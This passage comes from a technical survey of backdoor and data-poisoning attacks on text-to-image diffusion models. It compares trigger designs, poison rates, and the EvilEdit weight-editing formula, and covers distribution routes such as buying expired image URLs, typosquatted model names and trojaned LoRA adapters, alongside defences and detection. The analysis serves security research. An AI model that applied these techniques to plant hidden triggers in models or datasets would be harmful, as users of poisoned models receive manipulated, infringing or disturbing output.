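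Here p is the share of pictures from other classes that the attacker poisons, N_other is the number of pictures in those classes, and N_target is the number in the target class. With ten classes of equal size and p at 10%, s is 0.9/1.9, or 47%. The table compares s, calculated for equal class sizes, with what the models generated.

| Dataset | Poison rate | Pattern in training pictures with the target caption | Generated: pattern, wrong subject | Generated: pattern, right subject |
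|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | 5% | 31% | 33.8% | 16.4% |
| ImageNette | 10% | 47% | 54.0% | 19.4% |
| Caltech15 | 5% | 41% | 52.8% | 37.6% |
| Caltech15 | 10% | 58% | 69.6% | 24.4% |

The share of pictures with the wrong subject is only somewhat higher than s, so the model is mostly reproducing the mistakes in its captions. The pictures of the right subject with the pattern are more surprising, because the training data contained none. The model learned to associate the pattern with the caption and added it to pictures of garbage trucks as well. These pictures of the right subject with the pattern account for most of the amplification in all four rows.

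Guidance probably contributes to the amplification. Text-to-image software usually predicts the noise with and without the prompt, then exaggerates the difference so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. Because the pattern occurs only with the target caption, guidance should exaggerate it too. Pan and colleagues found more amplification with stronger guidance, especially at higher poison rates.

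Two further experiments separated the effects of the captions and the pattern. When the poisoned pictures had wrong captions but no pattern, the model generated pictures of the wrong subject, without the pattern. When they had the pattern but correct captions, the model still generated pictures with the pattern, but the subjects were always right.

The poison rate determines which effect is stronger. At 1%, most of the pictures with the pattern showed the right subject, but from about 5%, most showed the wrong one. Pan and colleagues call this change a phase transition.

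BiBadDiff may depend on simple prompts. Pan and colleagues compared it with BadT2I on 500 pictures of cats and dogs, with captions such as "A photo of a cat". At a poison rate of 50%, the attacker's patch appeared in 76% of BiBadDiff's pictures and 88% of BadT2I's. *BackdoorDM* used more realistic prompts, and BiBadDiff succeeded 34.1% of the time, compared with 99.6% for BadT2I's pixel backdoor. BiBadDiff's FID on ordinary prompts was 105, compared with 21 for BadT2I, which means its ordinary pictures were much worse and the attack would be easy to notice.

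### How a poisoned diffusion model can help a defender

Pan and colleagues also found three ways to use these effects to protect image classifiers. In each, the defender trains a diffusion model on a dataset that may be poisoned.

First, the generated pictures can help detect poisoning. They contain the pattern more often than the training pictures do, so existing detectors find it more easily. Pan and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random poisoned picture as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. On Caltech15 with the Hello Kitty pattern and a poison rate of 1%, the AUROC of the detector Cognitive Distillation rose from 0.551 on the training pictures to 0.803 on the generated ones. All three detectors improved in every setting, though in two cases by only 0.001.

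A defender can also train the classifier on generated pictures. At low poison rates, most generated pictures with the pattern show the right subject, so their labels are correct. On ImageNette with the square pattern and a poison rate of 1%, this reduced the attack's success rate against the classifier from 87.1% to 0.65%, and accuracy on clean pictures fell from 99.4% to 96.9%. At a poison rate of 5%, the attack still succeeded 55.6% of the time, because many more of the generated pictures showed the wrong subject.

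The diffusion model can also replace the classifier. To classify a picture, the defender adds noise to it, has the model predict that noise under each possible label, and picks the label with the smallest error. On CIFAR-10 with a poison rate of 1%, the attack succeeded 62.4% of the time against this classifier and 99.4% against an ordinary one. Because the poisoned model makes large errors around the pattern when it is given the correct label, ignoring the largest 10% of errors reduced the success rate further, to 13.6%, but also lowered accuracy from 95.6% to 92.3%. At a poison rate of 10%, the attack still succeeded 45.7% of the time when these errors were ignored.

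### SilentBadDiffusion: one picture in several pieces

*The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes SilentBadDiffusion, which Truong and colleagues abbreviate to SBD. The attack uses captions that match their pictures. It is meant to make a model reproduce a protected picture that never appears in the training data.

The attacker first has GPT-4V list the main elements of the protected picture and describe each in a few words, such as "teardrop-shaped tail". Segmentation software cuts out each element. GPT-4 then writes captions for different pictures, each caption containing one of the descriptions, and an inpainting model draws the rest of each picture around the element described. If the result looks too much like the protected picture, the attacker makes another.

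The victim fine-tunes a model on a dataset that includes these pictures. To activate the backdoor, the attacker writes a prompt that starts with a phrase such as "an image with" and lists all the descriptions. The model has learned which visual element matches each description, and it combines the elements into something close to the protected picture. The pictures in the experiments had just under five elements on average.

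Wang and colleagues write the attacker's two requirements as

F(M(y), x) > δ and F(x′, x) < τ for every poisoned picture x′

where x is the protected picture, y is the prompt, M is the fine-tuned model and F measures how similar two pictures are. The output has to resemble the protected picture closely, while no poisoned picture may do so.

The similarity measure F is the cosine similarity computed by SSCD, a network that detects copied images. An attack counts as successful if the score is above 0.5, a threshold taken from earlier research. For the Pokémon pictures in one experiment, the closest poisoned picture scored 0.44 on average and the closest clean picture scored 0.49, so a search for near-copies would not single out the poisoned ones.

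The threshold is a rough guide to what people would recognise as a copy. Wang and colleagues also tested a generated picture from Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. It scored 0.47 against Getty's photograph. They take this score as support for the threshold, although it is too low to count as a success under it.

They attacked Stable Diffusion v1.4 in two settings. In one, the victim fine-tuned it on about 840 Pokémon pictures, and the protected picture was another Pokémon. In the other, the clean data was 3,000 pictures from LAION, a large collection of captioned web images, and the protected picture came from the image generator Midjourney. The success rates are averages over 20 protected pictures, with 100 attempts per picture.

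| Poison rate | Pokémon | Midjourney |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1% | 17.1% |
| 10% | 32.9% | 47.6% |
| 15% | 37.3% | 55.2% |

The abstract reports that a poison rate of 0.20% can be enough for the attack to succeed. At that rate, with 118 poisoned pictures among 60,000 clean ones, the attack succeeded in 1.13% of attempts. That may be enough for an attacker who can keep generating pictures until one is a close copy, but it would be useless to someone who needs the backdoor to work the first time.

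### Does the number of poisoned pictures matter, or their share?

For language models, the number of poisoned samples seems to matter more than their share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The attack failed with 100 documents. The larger models trained on much more clean text, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

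Wang and colleagues' results look different. They kept the number of poisoned pictures at an average of 118 and added more clean ones:

| Clean pictures | Poisoned pictures | Poison rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 118 | 2.34% | 25.2% |
| 10,000 | 118 | 1.19% | 15.7% |
| 10,000 | 59 | 0.60% | 6.9% |
| 10,000 | 36 | 0.36% | 3.7% |
| 30,000 | 118 | 0.40% | 4.6% |
| 60,000 | 118 | 0.20% | 1.1% |

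In these experiments, the share of poisoned pictures predicts the attack's success much better than their number. Success rates were similar with 36 poisoned pictures among 10,000 (0.36%) and 118 among 30,000 (0.39%), although the second dataset had more than three times as many poisoned pictures.

The two studies differ in too many ways to show that poisoning works differently for images and text. The language models were trained from scratch, and the attack only had to make their output useless. SilentBadDiffusion has to make a pretrained model reproduce a particular picture. Its prompt also consists of ordinary phrases, and clean pictures may train the model to associate those phrases with other content.

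### Are more capable models easier to attack?

Wang and colleagues expected more capable models to be more vulnerable, because the attack depends on a model's ability to combine several described elements in one picture. They tested five versions of Stable Diffusion at a poison rate of 10%.

| Version | Pokémon | Midjourney |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 8.6% | 18.1% |
| 1.2 | 13.4% | 32.5% |
| 1.3 | 31.0% | 44.6% |
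| 1.4 | 32.9% | 47.6% |
| 1.5 | 31.4% | 45.5% |

Success increased up to version 1.4, and the first successful copy appeared earlier in training. The small drop for version 1.5 fits the explanation, because its developers built it from version 1.2 and an independent evaluation had rated it slightly below version 1.4.

But all five are versions of Stable Diffusion with different amounts of training. The results suggest that longer training made it more vulnerable. They provide little evidence about models with other designs, including the much more capable ones that have appeared since. The attack also needs a picture that divides into recognisable parts, a limitation Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

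### BAGM: three levels of access

BAGM (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) makes a model draw branded products when the prompt mentions generic ones. The attack has surface, shallow and deep versions, which change different parts of the system.

The surface attack requires no training. After the software splits the prompt into tokens, a few lines of added code detect the token for "burger" and insert the tokens for "McDonald's" before it, after it, or in its place. The model then draws what it would have if the user had typed the brand name. Vice and colleagues admit that an expert could easily find this code, but most people would not notice it inside a large software package.

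The shallow attack fine-tunes the text encoder, and the deep attack fine-tunes the U-Net. For both, Vice and colleagues collected 3,000 stock images from the web and kept 1,376 with a clear logo: 257 of McDonald's burgers, 618 of Coca-Cola drinks and 501 of Starbucks coffee. They used 250 images of each, captioned "burger", "drink" and "coffee". These captions are accurate, and the bias arises because every burger is from McDonald's.

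They tested the attacks on Stable Diffusion and two other text-to-image models, Kandinsky and DeepFloyd-IF, with everyday prompts that mentioned one of the three products. The first figure in each cell is the share of pictures that CLIP classified as branded rather than as the generic product or anything else. The second is the share whose automatically generated captions mentioned the brand.

| Model | Surface | Shallow | Deep |
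|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 47% / 12% | 88% / 39% | 76% / 25% |
| Kandinsky | 70% / 20% | 69% / 25% | 60% / 29% |
| DeepFloyd-IF | 88% / 34% | 71% / 17% | 67% / 8% |

The two measures give very different impressions. CLIP may choose the brand because of a red cup or a familiar wrapper, while the captioning program has to name the brand without being given it as an option. The paper's ratios also imply that CLIP classified roughly 14% to 22% of the clean models' pictures as branded.

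### Does "dataset only" describe all three attacks?

In BiBadDiff and SilentBadDiffusion, the attacker only has to poison the training data, and somebody else can train the model in the usual way. BAGM's attacks do not work this way. Its surface attack changes no training data. In its shallow and deep attacks, the attacker chooses which part of the model to train and for how long, and then publishes the result.

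| Attack | What the attacker adds | Who trains the model |
|---|---|---|
| BiBadDiff | Pictures with a pattern and the wrong caption | The victim |
| SilentBadDiffusion | Pictures with one element each and a matching caption | The victim |
| BAGM, surface | Code that edits the encoded prompt | Nobody |
| BAGM, shallow | Branded pictures with generic captions | The attacker, who trains the text encoder |
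| BAGM, deep | Branded pictures with generic captions | The attacker, who trains the U-Net |

BAGM's row in the survey table has no tick under loss function because Vice and colleagues did not need a special loss. But an attacker can control training without changing the loss, and the table has no column for that.

An attacker could try the deep attack by planting branded pictures in another developer's data. Vice and colleagues fine-tuned only on branded pictures, so we can't predict from their results how well this would work. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) is a closer test. It uses poisoned data to make logos appear in a model's pictures without any trigger in the prompt.

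### Which kind of access is more plausible?

An attacker who publishes a finished model can use any method in the survey table. When the target is a developer that trains its own model on scraped data, planting pictures in that data is much more plausible than the other methods, but attacks that work this way are less reliable.

Wang and colleagues describe one way to poison the training data. Large image datasets often consist of web addresses and captions, and developers download the pictures later. Some of the addresses expire, so an attacker can buy them and put new pictures there. Earlier research found this practical. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that changing the captions is harder, because the developer may already have a copy.

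This difficulty matters less for BiBadDiff, because an attacker could buy a web address where the picture's caption already mentions a garbage truck, and replace the picture with one of a dog with the pattern. SilentBadDiffusion needs captions with particular phrases, such as "teardrop-shaped tail", which few existing captions will contain. The attacker would probably have to publish new web pages and wait for a future dataset to include them. The owner of a page can control both the picture and the caption in a dataset like COYO-700M, the source of Wang and colleagues' 60,000 clean pictures, because it takes its captions from the descriptions that web pages attach to their images.

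SilentBadDiffusion's poisoned data is more likely than BiBadDiff's to get through a developer's data cleaning. Developers often remove pictures that don't fit their captions, and *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) notes that such mismatches make poisoned data easier to detect. This filtering could remove much of BiBadDiff's poison but should accept SilentBadDiffusion's matching pairs. Developers who use a model to write new captions would also correct BiBadDiff's false ones and might reword the phrases that SilentBadDiffusion needs. But the captioning model is another target, and *The Alignment Illusion* describes an attack that poisons it.

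Poisoning may work even on very large scraped datasets, because the effect in BiBadDiff depends on the share of poisoned pictures among those with the target caption. If a collection of a billion pictures has only 1,000 of some rare object, adding 900 poisoned ones would bring that share to 47%, the same as in the ImageNette experiment. Pan and colleagues did not test this, and the largest dataset in Wang and colleagues' experiments had about 60,000 pictures.

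## Can a backdoor be added by changing only a small part of the model?

An attacker can add a backdoor by changing about 2% of a model's weights, or even by adding a single entry to its vocabulary. The survey table doesn't show this because its three columns for "required manipulated components" cover only what the attacker changes in training: the dataset, the loss function and the diffusion processes. It has no column for which part of the finished model carries the backdoor, such as the text encoder, the denoiser or the denoiser's cross-attention layers.

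These parts differ greatly in size. Stable Diffusion has 1,066 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, according to *BadBlocks* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025). The U-Net has 859 million, the text encoder has 123 million, and the rest belong to the network that compresses and restores images. BadT2I trains the whole U-Net, and Rickrolling trains the whole text encoder.

### Teaching a model the wrong subject

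To personalise a text-to-image model, a user picks an identifier, such as "[V] dog", and fine-tunes the model on a few photographs of their dog with that identifier in the captions. The prompt "a [V] dog on a beach" then produces an image of that dog on a beach.

Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack*, turned this into the attack that the survey table calls PaaS. They paired the identifier with photographs that did not match it, so that "[V] dog" came to mean a pink backpack, for example. Four to six photographs of one object were enough. This attack produces one specific object or person, whereas BadT2I's object backdoor produces any cat. They consider this more dangerous because a picture of a particular president can cause more trouble than a picture of an unknown person.

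The two personalisation methods tested were Textual Inversion and DreamBooth. Textual Inversion adds a new token to the text encoder's dictionary and trains only that token's vector, which has 768 numbers in Stable Diffusion v1.5. The U-Net denoiser and the vectors for all existing tokens stay the same. DreamBooth builds its identifier from existing tokens and fine-tunes the U-Net, while the text encoder stays the same.

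The difference matters when the trigger consists of ordinary words. Huang and colleagues used "beautiful car" as a trigger for pictures of a particular dog. Textual Inversion treats the whole phrase as one new token, so the phrase produced the dog, while "beautiful" and "car" kept their usual meanings. With DreamBooth, the U-Net receives the ordinary vectors for the two words and has to learn that together they mean a dog. The phrase produced the dog only some of the time, and the backdoor also affected prompts that contained just one of the words.

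To measure the damage, Huang and colleagues made ten backdoored models with each method, using "[V] car" and "[V] fridge" as triggers and five objects as targets. They prompted the models for ordinary things, without the trigger, and used CLIP to check the pictures. The table gives the average share of pictures that showed what was requested.

| Prompt | Clean model | Textual Inversion | DreamBooth |
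|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack | 98% | 99% | 9% |
| Can | 96% | 99% | 42% |
| Dog | 100% | 100% | 43% |
| Car | 100% | 99% | 21% |
| Fridge | 94% | 99% | 6% |

DreamBooth damaged much more than the words in the trigger. In the model that turned "[V] car" into a dog, only 15% of the pictures for "car" showed a car. This conflicts with the paper's example pictures for the same trigger, from which Huang and colleagues conclude that the model's concept of a car was unaffected.

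Some of this damage may come from the training settings. DreamBooth has an optional loss term that protects existing concepts by also training the model on ordinary pictures of the same class. Huang and colleagues used the default settings of Hugging Face's training program, which leave this term off.

Textual Inversion was also more reliable than DreamBooth. It succeeded at least 99% of the time for every trigger and target, while DreamBooth's success rate ranged from 44% to 100%. Both methods worked better when more of the photographs showed the target. When only three of the six showed it, Textual Inversion succeeded 75% of the time with "[V] car" and 49% with "[V] fridge".

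*BackdoorDM* separately compares attacks that replace a dog with a cat. GPT-4o judged that Textual Inversion succeeded 88.7% of the time and DreamBooth 51.3%. Without the trigger, Textual Inversion's FID was 18.4 and DreamBooth's was 38.3. But Textual Inversion's triggered pictures kept only 30% of the other details in the prompt, compared with 60% for DreamBooth, so a user who asked for a dog on a red sofa might notice that the sofa was missing too.

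A backdoor added through Textual Inversion is weak because it depends on a new dictionary entry. Huang and colleagues suggest that a defender could test the new tokens, but they consider this difficult because the defender doesn't know which of the tens of thousands of tokens are new. Finding them should be easy for a model based on Stable Diffusion, since the original dictionary is public and a program can compare it with the model's. The trigger also stops working if the user loads the original dictionary.

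### Does PaaS change the loss function?

The survey table ticks both training dataset and loss function for PaaS, but the loss function tick appears to be a mistake. Both methods minimise the ordinary loss, and Huang and colleagues changed only the photographs paired with the identifier. Textual Inversion trains different parameters from ordinary fine-tuning, but the table has no column for that difference. Without the loss function tick, PaaS would have the same single tick as BAGM. In both cases the attacker still has to run the training and publish the result.

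### EvilEdit: calculating the new weights

*EvilEdit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) adds a backdoor without training. It changes only the key and value matrices in the U-Net's cross-attention layers. The prompt affects the image only through these layers. If the edited matrices give the same output for "beautiful cat" as the original matrices gave for "zebra", the rest of the U-Net processes "beautiful cat" as it would "zebra".

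For each original matrix W, the attacker therefore looks for a new matrix W* that makes the following sum as small as possible:

‖W* · c_trigger − W · c_target‖² + λ · ‖W* − W‖²

Here c_trigger and c_target are the encoded trigger and target. The first term makes the new matrix treat the trigger as the original matrix treated the target. The second keeps the new matrix close to the original, and λ sets how much that counts. Minimising this sum does not require gradual training, because it has an exact solution. If the trigger is a single vector, the solution simplifies to

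W* = W + W · (c_target − c_trigger) · c_triggerᵀ / (‖c_trigger‖² + λ)

Multiplying this by c_trigger gives nearly W · c_target when λ is small compared with ‖c_trigger‖², so the trigger now acts like the target. The edit also moves every other word towards the target, in proportion to how much its vector overlaps with the trigger's. The word "cat" overlaps a lot with "beautiful cat", so without protection it could produce the target on its own. Wang and colleagues prevented this by adding a term for each word in the trigger that keeps the matrix's output for that word unchanged.

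The edit changed 19.2 million parameters, or 2.2% of the U-Net. Wang and colleagues compared it with three earlier attacks on Stable Diffusion v1.5, using "beautiful cat" as the trigger and a zebra as the target. The clean model's FID was 16.16.

| Attack | Success rate | FID without the trigger | Time | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 98.4% | 17.11 | 64 seconds | 635,561 texts |
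| BadT2I | 47.5% | 16.52 | 12 hours | 500 |
| PaaS with DreamBooth | 69.8% | 21.06 | 144 seconds | 6 |
| EvilEdit | 100% | 16.29 | 1 second | 0 |

EvilEdit's 100% success rate comes from 1,000 pictures made with one prompt, "a photo of a beautiful cat". In *BackdoorDM*, which used more varied captions and replaced dogs with cats, the edit took 17 seconds, and its success rate was 61.1% as measured by GPT-4o and 37.1% as measured by an image classifier. EvilEdit is probably less reliable than its own paper suggests, but it kept 85% of the other details in the prompt, more than any of the other four attacks that replaced objects.

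EvilEdit can also use a picture as its target. The attacker first runs Textual Inversion for about five minutes to find a vector that makes the model draw something like that picture, then uses the vector as c_target. Because the search isn't limited to vectors that existing words produce, the attacker can get a fairly specific object from a denoiser that has never trained on it, as Huang and colleagues also did.

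The backdoor survived some further training. After 1,500 steps of fine-tuning on Pokémon pictures, it still succeeded up to 80% or 90% of the time. (The paper gives both figures.)

Wang and colleagues imagine an attacker who spreads the edited model by uploading it under a name easily mistaken for the original publisher's, such as "runwaym1" (with the digit 1) instead of "runwayml".

EvilEdit would have no tick in any of the survey table's three component columns, because it uses no poisoned data, involves no training and so no change to the training loss, and doesn't change the diffusion processes. Three empty cells under "required manipulated components" might lead a reader to conclude that the attacker doesn't have to change anything. Like EvilEdit, SemBD, the attack from Chen and colleagues that uses a prompt's meaning as its trigger, changes the key and value matrices, but it does so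 by training them.

### Models with several text encoders

Stable Diffusion v1.5 has one text encoder, so an attacker who changes it controls everything the denoiser receives about the prompt. Stable Diffusion 3 has three: CLIP-L with 123 million parameters, CLIP-G with 695 million and T5-XXL with almost 4.8 billion. If the attacker changes only one of them, the other two still encode the original prompt.

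*Tuning Just Enough* (March 2026) tested backdoors in every combination of the three encoders. It used Rickrolling's method to train a backdoor into each encoder separately, with a Cyrillic o as the trigger, and then combined backdoored and clean encoders in one model. It tried four kinds of target: a completely different picture, a different object, a different style, and a different action, such as two people touching instead of one pointing at the other.

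They then repeated the attack using LoRA adapters instead of full training. The table shows the smallest set of encoders that worked about as well as all three.

| Target | Encoders needed | Success, training all their weights | Success, training adapters | Parameters in the adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | All three | 97.8% | 99% | 11.4 million |
| Object | CLIP-G | 100% | 99% | 6.3 million |
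| Style | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 99.6% | 100% | 8.1 million |
| Action | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 76% | 77% | 8.1 million |

The adapters contain at most about 0.2% as many parameters as the three encoders together. With the adapters, the model's FID on ordinary prompts stayed within 0.6 of the clean model's 24.5.

Replacing the whole picture is harder because any clean encoder still supplies a description of the original scene. With both CLIP encoders backdoored and T5 clean, the attack succeeded 70% of the time. When the attack changed only an action, backdooring T5 as well left the success rate at 76%. The researchers suggest that the denoiser determines much of how two figures are positioned.

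It is more surprising that a single backdoored encoder can replace an object when the outputs of two clean encoders conflict with its own. The position of the trigger may be part of the reason. In these tests the Cyrillic o was in the word "dog", so the clean encoders also received a misspelt word and may have given the denoiser little information about a dog. In the whole-picture tests the trigger was in a random word, and the clean encoders could still encode the rest of the prompt. If the trigger were elsewhere in the sentence, a backdoor in CLIP-G alone might therefore not be enough to replace the dog.

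The results are also specific to this model. An earlier attack, TWIST, made FLUX generate cats instead of dogs by changing only T5, one of FLUX's two text encoders.

### Selected blocks of the denoiser

A U-Net consists of a series of blocks. BadBlocks trains only some layers in the blocks that enlarge the image and freezes everything else. This changes 18 million parameters, or 1.7% of the model.

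Wu and colleagues report success rates of at least 99.8% on Stable Diffusion v1.5, Stable Diffusion v2.1 and Realistic Vision v4.0. They measured success by how similar the output was to a target picture. The average structural similarity was between 0.69 and 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match, so the outputs resembled the target but did not copy it exactly. FID rose from 18.0 to 18.8 on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and fell slightly on the other two models.

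BadBlocks took 1.4 hours and 5.6 gigabytes of graphics memory for one pass through 20,000 examples, compared with 7.5 hours and 18.5 gigabytes for BadT2I. An ordinary gaming card can therefore run BadBlocks. VillanDiffusion's caption experiments trained small LoRA matrices and left the text encoder frozen, but Wu and colleagues list VillanDiffusion as changing all 1,066 million parameters, which makes their comparison of the two attacks too favourable to BadBlocks.

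Training more blocks did not make the BadBlocks backdoor stronger, and training too many made it weaker. Training only one type of layer inside a block was not enough. The drawback of training so few weights is that, at poison rates below 10%, BadBlocks still produced the target but had trouble drawing it in high resolution. Pan and colleagues, who introduced STEBA, also found that backdoor attacks on text-to-image models usually involve more of the network than necessary, which they call spatial redundancy.

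BadBlocks uses the ordinary loss, so it would have one tick in the survey table, under training dataset. Wu and colleagues also combined it with the triggers from Rickrolling and got success rates of about 98% to 99%. They describe this as an improvement to Rickrolling, but if only the U-Net's blocks change, the text encoder is clean, and the result is a different attack that uses the same triggers.

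### Backdoors in downloadable adapters

The attacks described so far require the victim to download a whole model or text encoder. Many users instead keep a model they trust and add LoRA adapters, small files that let it generate a particular style or subject. Popular adapters on sharing sites such as Civitai can have hundreds of thousands of downloads.

An adapter is small because it stores each change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. A full change to a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million numbers. A rank-8 adapter instead stores a 1,000 by 8 matrix and an 8 by 1,000 matrix, which have 16,000 numbers in total.

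*When LoRA Betrays* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes MasqLoRA, an attack that hides a backdoor in a LoRA adapter. The adapter draws attractive cars when the prompt mentions a car, as advertised, but "cool car" produces a cat, a dog or a plane, depending on the version. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, simply training an adapter on poisoned data succeeded 5.4% of the time, while MasqLoRA succeeded 99.8% of the time. On the larger Stable Diffusion XL, MasqLoRA succeeded 99.6% of the time.

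Lyu and colleagues say plain poisoning fails because the two prompts are so similar. The text encoder gives "car" and "cool car" almost the same vectors, so a small adapter struggles to learn to produce completely different pictures for them. VillanDiffusion had a similar problem with triggers that hardly changed the encoded caption. MasqLoRA adds a loss term that moves the trigger's encoding towards "cat" and away from "car". It also gives the poisoned examples more weight in the early, noisy steps of generation, which determine the picture's overall layout. In the survey table, it would have ticks for both the dataset and the loss function.

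The comparison with plain poisoning is slightly uneven because MasqLoRA's adapter had 28 million parameters and the plain one had 15 million. The extra loss term still seems to matter. The success rate was low when Lyu and colleagues removed it, and the word "car" alone began to produce images of cats when they gave it too much weight.

They also made adapters for six artistic styles that produced violent, sexual or otherwise disturbing pictures when the prompt contained "high-quality" before the name of the style. These succeeded 75% to 88% of the time. People often add "high-quality" to prompts, so many users would activate this backdoor by accident. That would do more harm than a rare trigger, but it would also damage the adapter's reputation sooner.

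Users often load several adapters at once. When Lyu and colleagues combined four backdoored object adapters, the attack's success rate fell only to 91.6%, but combining four backdoored style adapters reduced it from 81.4% to 65.5%. Ordinary pictures also matched their prompts less well. The tests did not cover the more likely case, in which a user loads one backdoored adapter with several harmless ones.

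Adapters are easier to inspect than whole models because the original model is available for comparison. Lyu and colleagues suggest measuring how similarly the model represents "car" and "cool car", with and without the adapter. A harmless adapter changes the similarity slightly, but with their backdoored adapter it fell sharply. The inspector has to guess which words to compare, and Lyu and colleagues recommend starting with common words around the adapter's main subject.

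### The altered recipe and the altered part

The table below lists what each attack changes in training and what it changes in the model. None of them changes the diffusion processes.

| Attack | Training dataset | Loss function | Part that carries the backdoor | Parameters changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaaS, Textual Inversion | ✓ | | The vector for one new token | 768 |
| PaaS, DreamBooth | ✓ | | The whole U-Net | About 860 million |
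| EvilEdit | | | Key and value matrices in the U-Net | 19.2 million |
| Adapters for Stable Diffusion 3 | ✓ | ✓ | One, two or three text encoders | 6.3 to 11.4 million |
| BadBlocks | ✓ | | Some enlarging blocks of the U-Net | 18 million |
| MasqLoRA | ✓ | ✓ | A separate file for the text encoder and U-Net | 28 million |

Readers can infer almost nothing about the last two columns from the ticks. Both versions of PaaS have the same tick, although one changes about a million times as many parameters as the other. The number of parameters changed doesn't measure harm either, since the version that changes only 768 was the more reliable of the two.

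The part that carries the backdoor determines how a user can remove it. Restoring the original dictionary disables the Textual Inversion attack, and replacing the text encoders with clean ones would repair the Stable Diffusion 3 model. Removing EvilEdit or BadBlocks would require a clean U-Net. MasqLoRA is the easiest to undo as long as the adapter remains a separate file, because the user can stop loading it. But people also merge adapters into a model and publish the combined version. Anyone who downloads that version has no separate file to remove, because the backdoor is in the model's ordinary weights.

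## What are the attacks meant to make the model do?

In the "main application" column of the survey table, nine of the ten entries name a task the model performs for its users, such as text-to-image generation. The entry for SilentBadDiffusion names the attacker's goal, "copyright infringement", although the attacked model's task is text-to-image generation, as in BadT2I. If the column listed purposes, BAGM's entry would be advertising. Most of the other attacks would have no obvious entry, because their outputs, such as a picture of a hat, only demonstrate that the attack works.

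In their text, Truong and colleagues discuss purposes including sensitive images, advertising, fake news, and damage to applications that other developers build on a backdoored model. One attack can serve several of these purposes, so it helps to describe the output separately from the attacker's reasons for wanting it. For example, an attacker who can replace one object with another could use the method to promote a product or embarrass a politician.

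### Five types of target

*BackdoorDM* sorts the outputs into five types:

| Target type | Example | Measures of success with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed image | The same picture of a cat every time | MSE |
| Image patch | The requested picture with a pattern in one corner | MSE, CLIP score, success rate, share of the prompt preserved |
| Added object | A dog and a zebra when the prompt mentions only a dog | CLIP score, success rate, share of the prompt preserved |
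| Replaced object | A cat when the prompt mentions a dog | CLIP score, success rate, share of the prompt preserved |
| Added style | The requested picture in black and white | CLIP score, success rate, share of the prompt preserved |

A fixed image replaces everything the user asked for, so there is nothing to preserve. With the other types of attack, the user could become suspicious if details they asked for are missing. Earlier papers mostly measured whether the target appeared and ignored the rest of the picture.

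*BackdoorDM* uses GPT-4o to measure preservation rate and utility. For the preservation rate, GPT-4o lists the objects and descriptions in the prompt that are unrelated to the target, turns each into a yes-or-no question, and answers the questions from the picture. If three of four answers are yes, the picture scores 75%. For utility, GPT-4o does the same with prompts that have no trigger, but asks about everything in the prompt.

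The benchmark paper proposes adding an object to the image as an attack goal. It adapts EvilEdit to turn one dog into three and BadT2I to add a zebra, but it shows only example pictures, so it is unclear how reliably either attack works.

### How the nine attacks performed

For attacks meant to produce a fixed image, the benchmark used a picture of a cat as the target. It ran the four unconditional attacks on CIFAR-10 with a poison rate of 10%, and the caption version of VillanDiffusion on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with pictures of faces.

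| Attack | MSE with the trigger | FID without it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 0.020 | 18.2 | 1.1 hours |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.030 | 13.5 | 1.1 hours |
| TrojDiff | 0.070 | 19.7 | 23 hours |
| InviBackdoor | 0.095 | 58.2 | 9 hours |
| VillanDiffusion, captions | 0.001 | 28.8 | 29 hours |

Some of these results are much worse than those in the original papers. TrojDiff's MSE is thousands of times higher, and InviBackdoor's is about 30 times higher, with an FID about five times as high. The targets and settings may have differed, but the gaps suggest that these two attacks are harder to reproduce than their papers imply. *BackdoorDM*'s conclusion that the caption attack sacrifices a lot of image quality rests on an unreliable comparison, because that attack's FID comes from a different model and different pictures.

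The remaining attacks ran on Stable Diffusion v1.5. All the percentages below are GPT-4o's judgements.

| Target | Attack | Target present | Rest of the prompt preserved | Accuracy without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog becomes cat | Rickrolling | 96.8% | 5.5% | 83.4% |
| Dog becomes cat | PaaS, Textual Inversion | 88.7% | 30.3% | 84.3% |
| Dog becomes cat | EvilEdit | 61.1% | 85.3% | 83.0% |
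| Dog becomes cat | PaaS, DreamBooth | 51.3% | 60.2% | 70.9% |
| Dog becomes cat | BadT2I | 40.3% | 82.2% | 83.9% |
| Patch | BadT2I | 99.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
| Patch | BiBadDiff | 34.1% | 25.7% | 19.5% |
| Black and white | Rickrolling | 96.3% | 65.9% | 86.2% |
| Black and white | BadT2I | 91.3% | 90.7% | 84.8% |

Among the attacks that replace a dog with a cat, the two that succeed most often preserve the least of the prompt. The trade-off isn't strict, since EvilEdit did better than BadT2I on both measures. Rickrolling's 5.5% is partly due to the benchmark using the version that replaces the whole prompt, which is designed to discard the other details. That version would fit better in a separate category for attacks that change the whole scene.

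BadT2I did badly at replacing objects but well at adding patches and styles. *BackdoorDM* suggests that a target is easier to reach when it doesn't conflict with the prompt. If the prompt is for a dog, the picture can include both the dog and a patch, but a cat has to replace the dog. This explains the results better than Zhai and colleagues' view that diffusion models learn pixels faster than meanings, because a style such as black and white changes the whole picture rather than a few fixed pixels.

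An ordinary image classifier gave lower success rates for object replacement, for example 24.8% for BadT2I. But it also recognised a dog in only about half of the pictures generated from prompts without the trigger, so it probably missed many cats too.

### Sabotaging a model that protects a classifier

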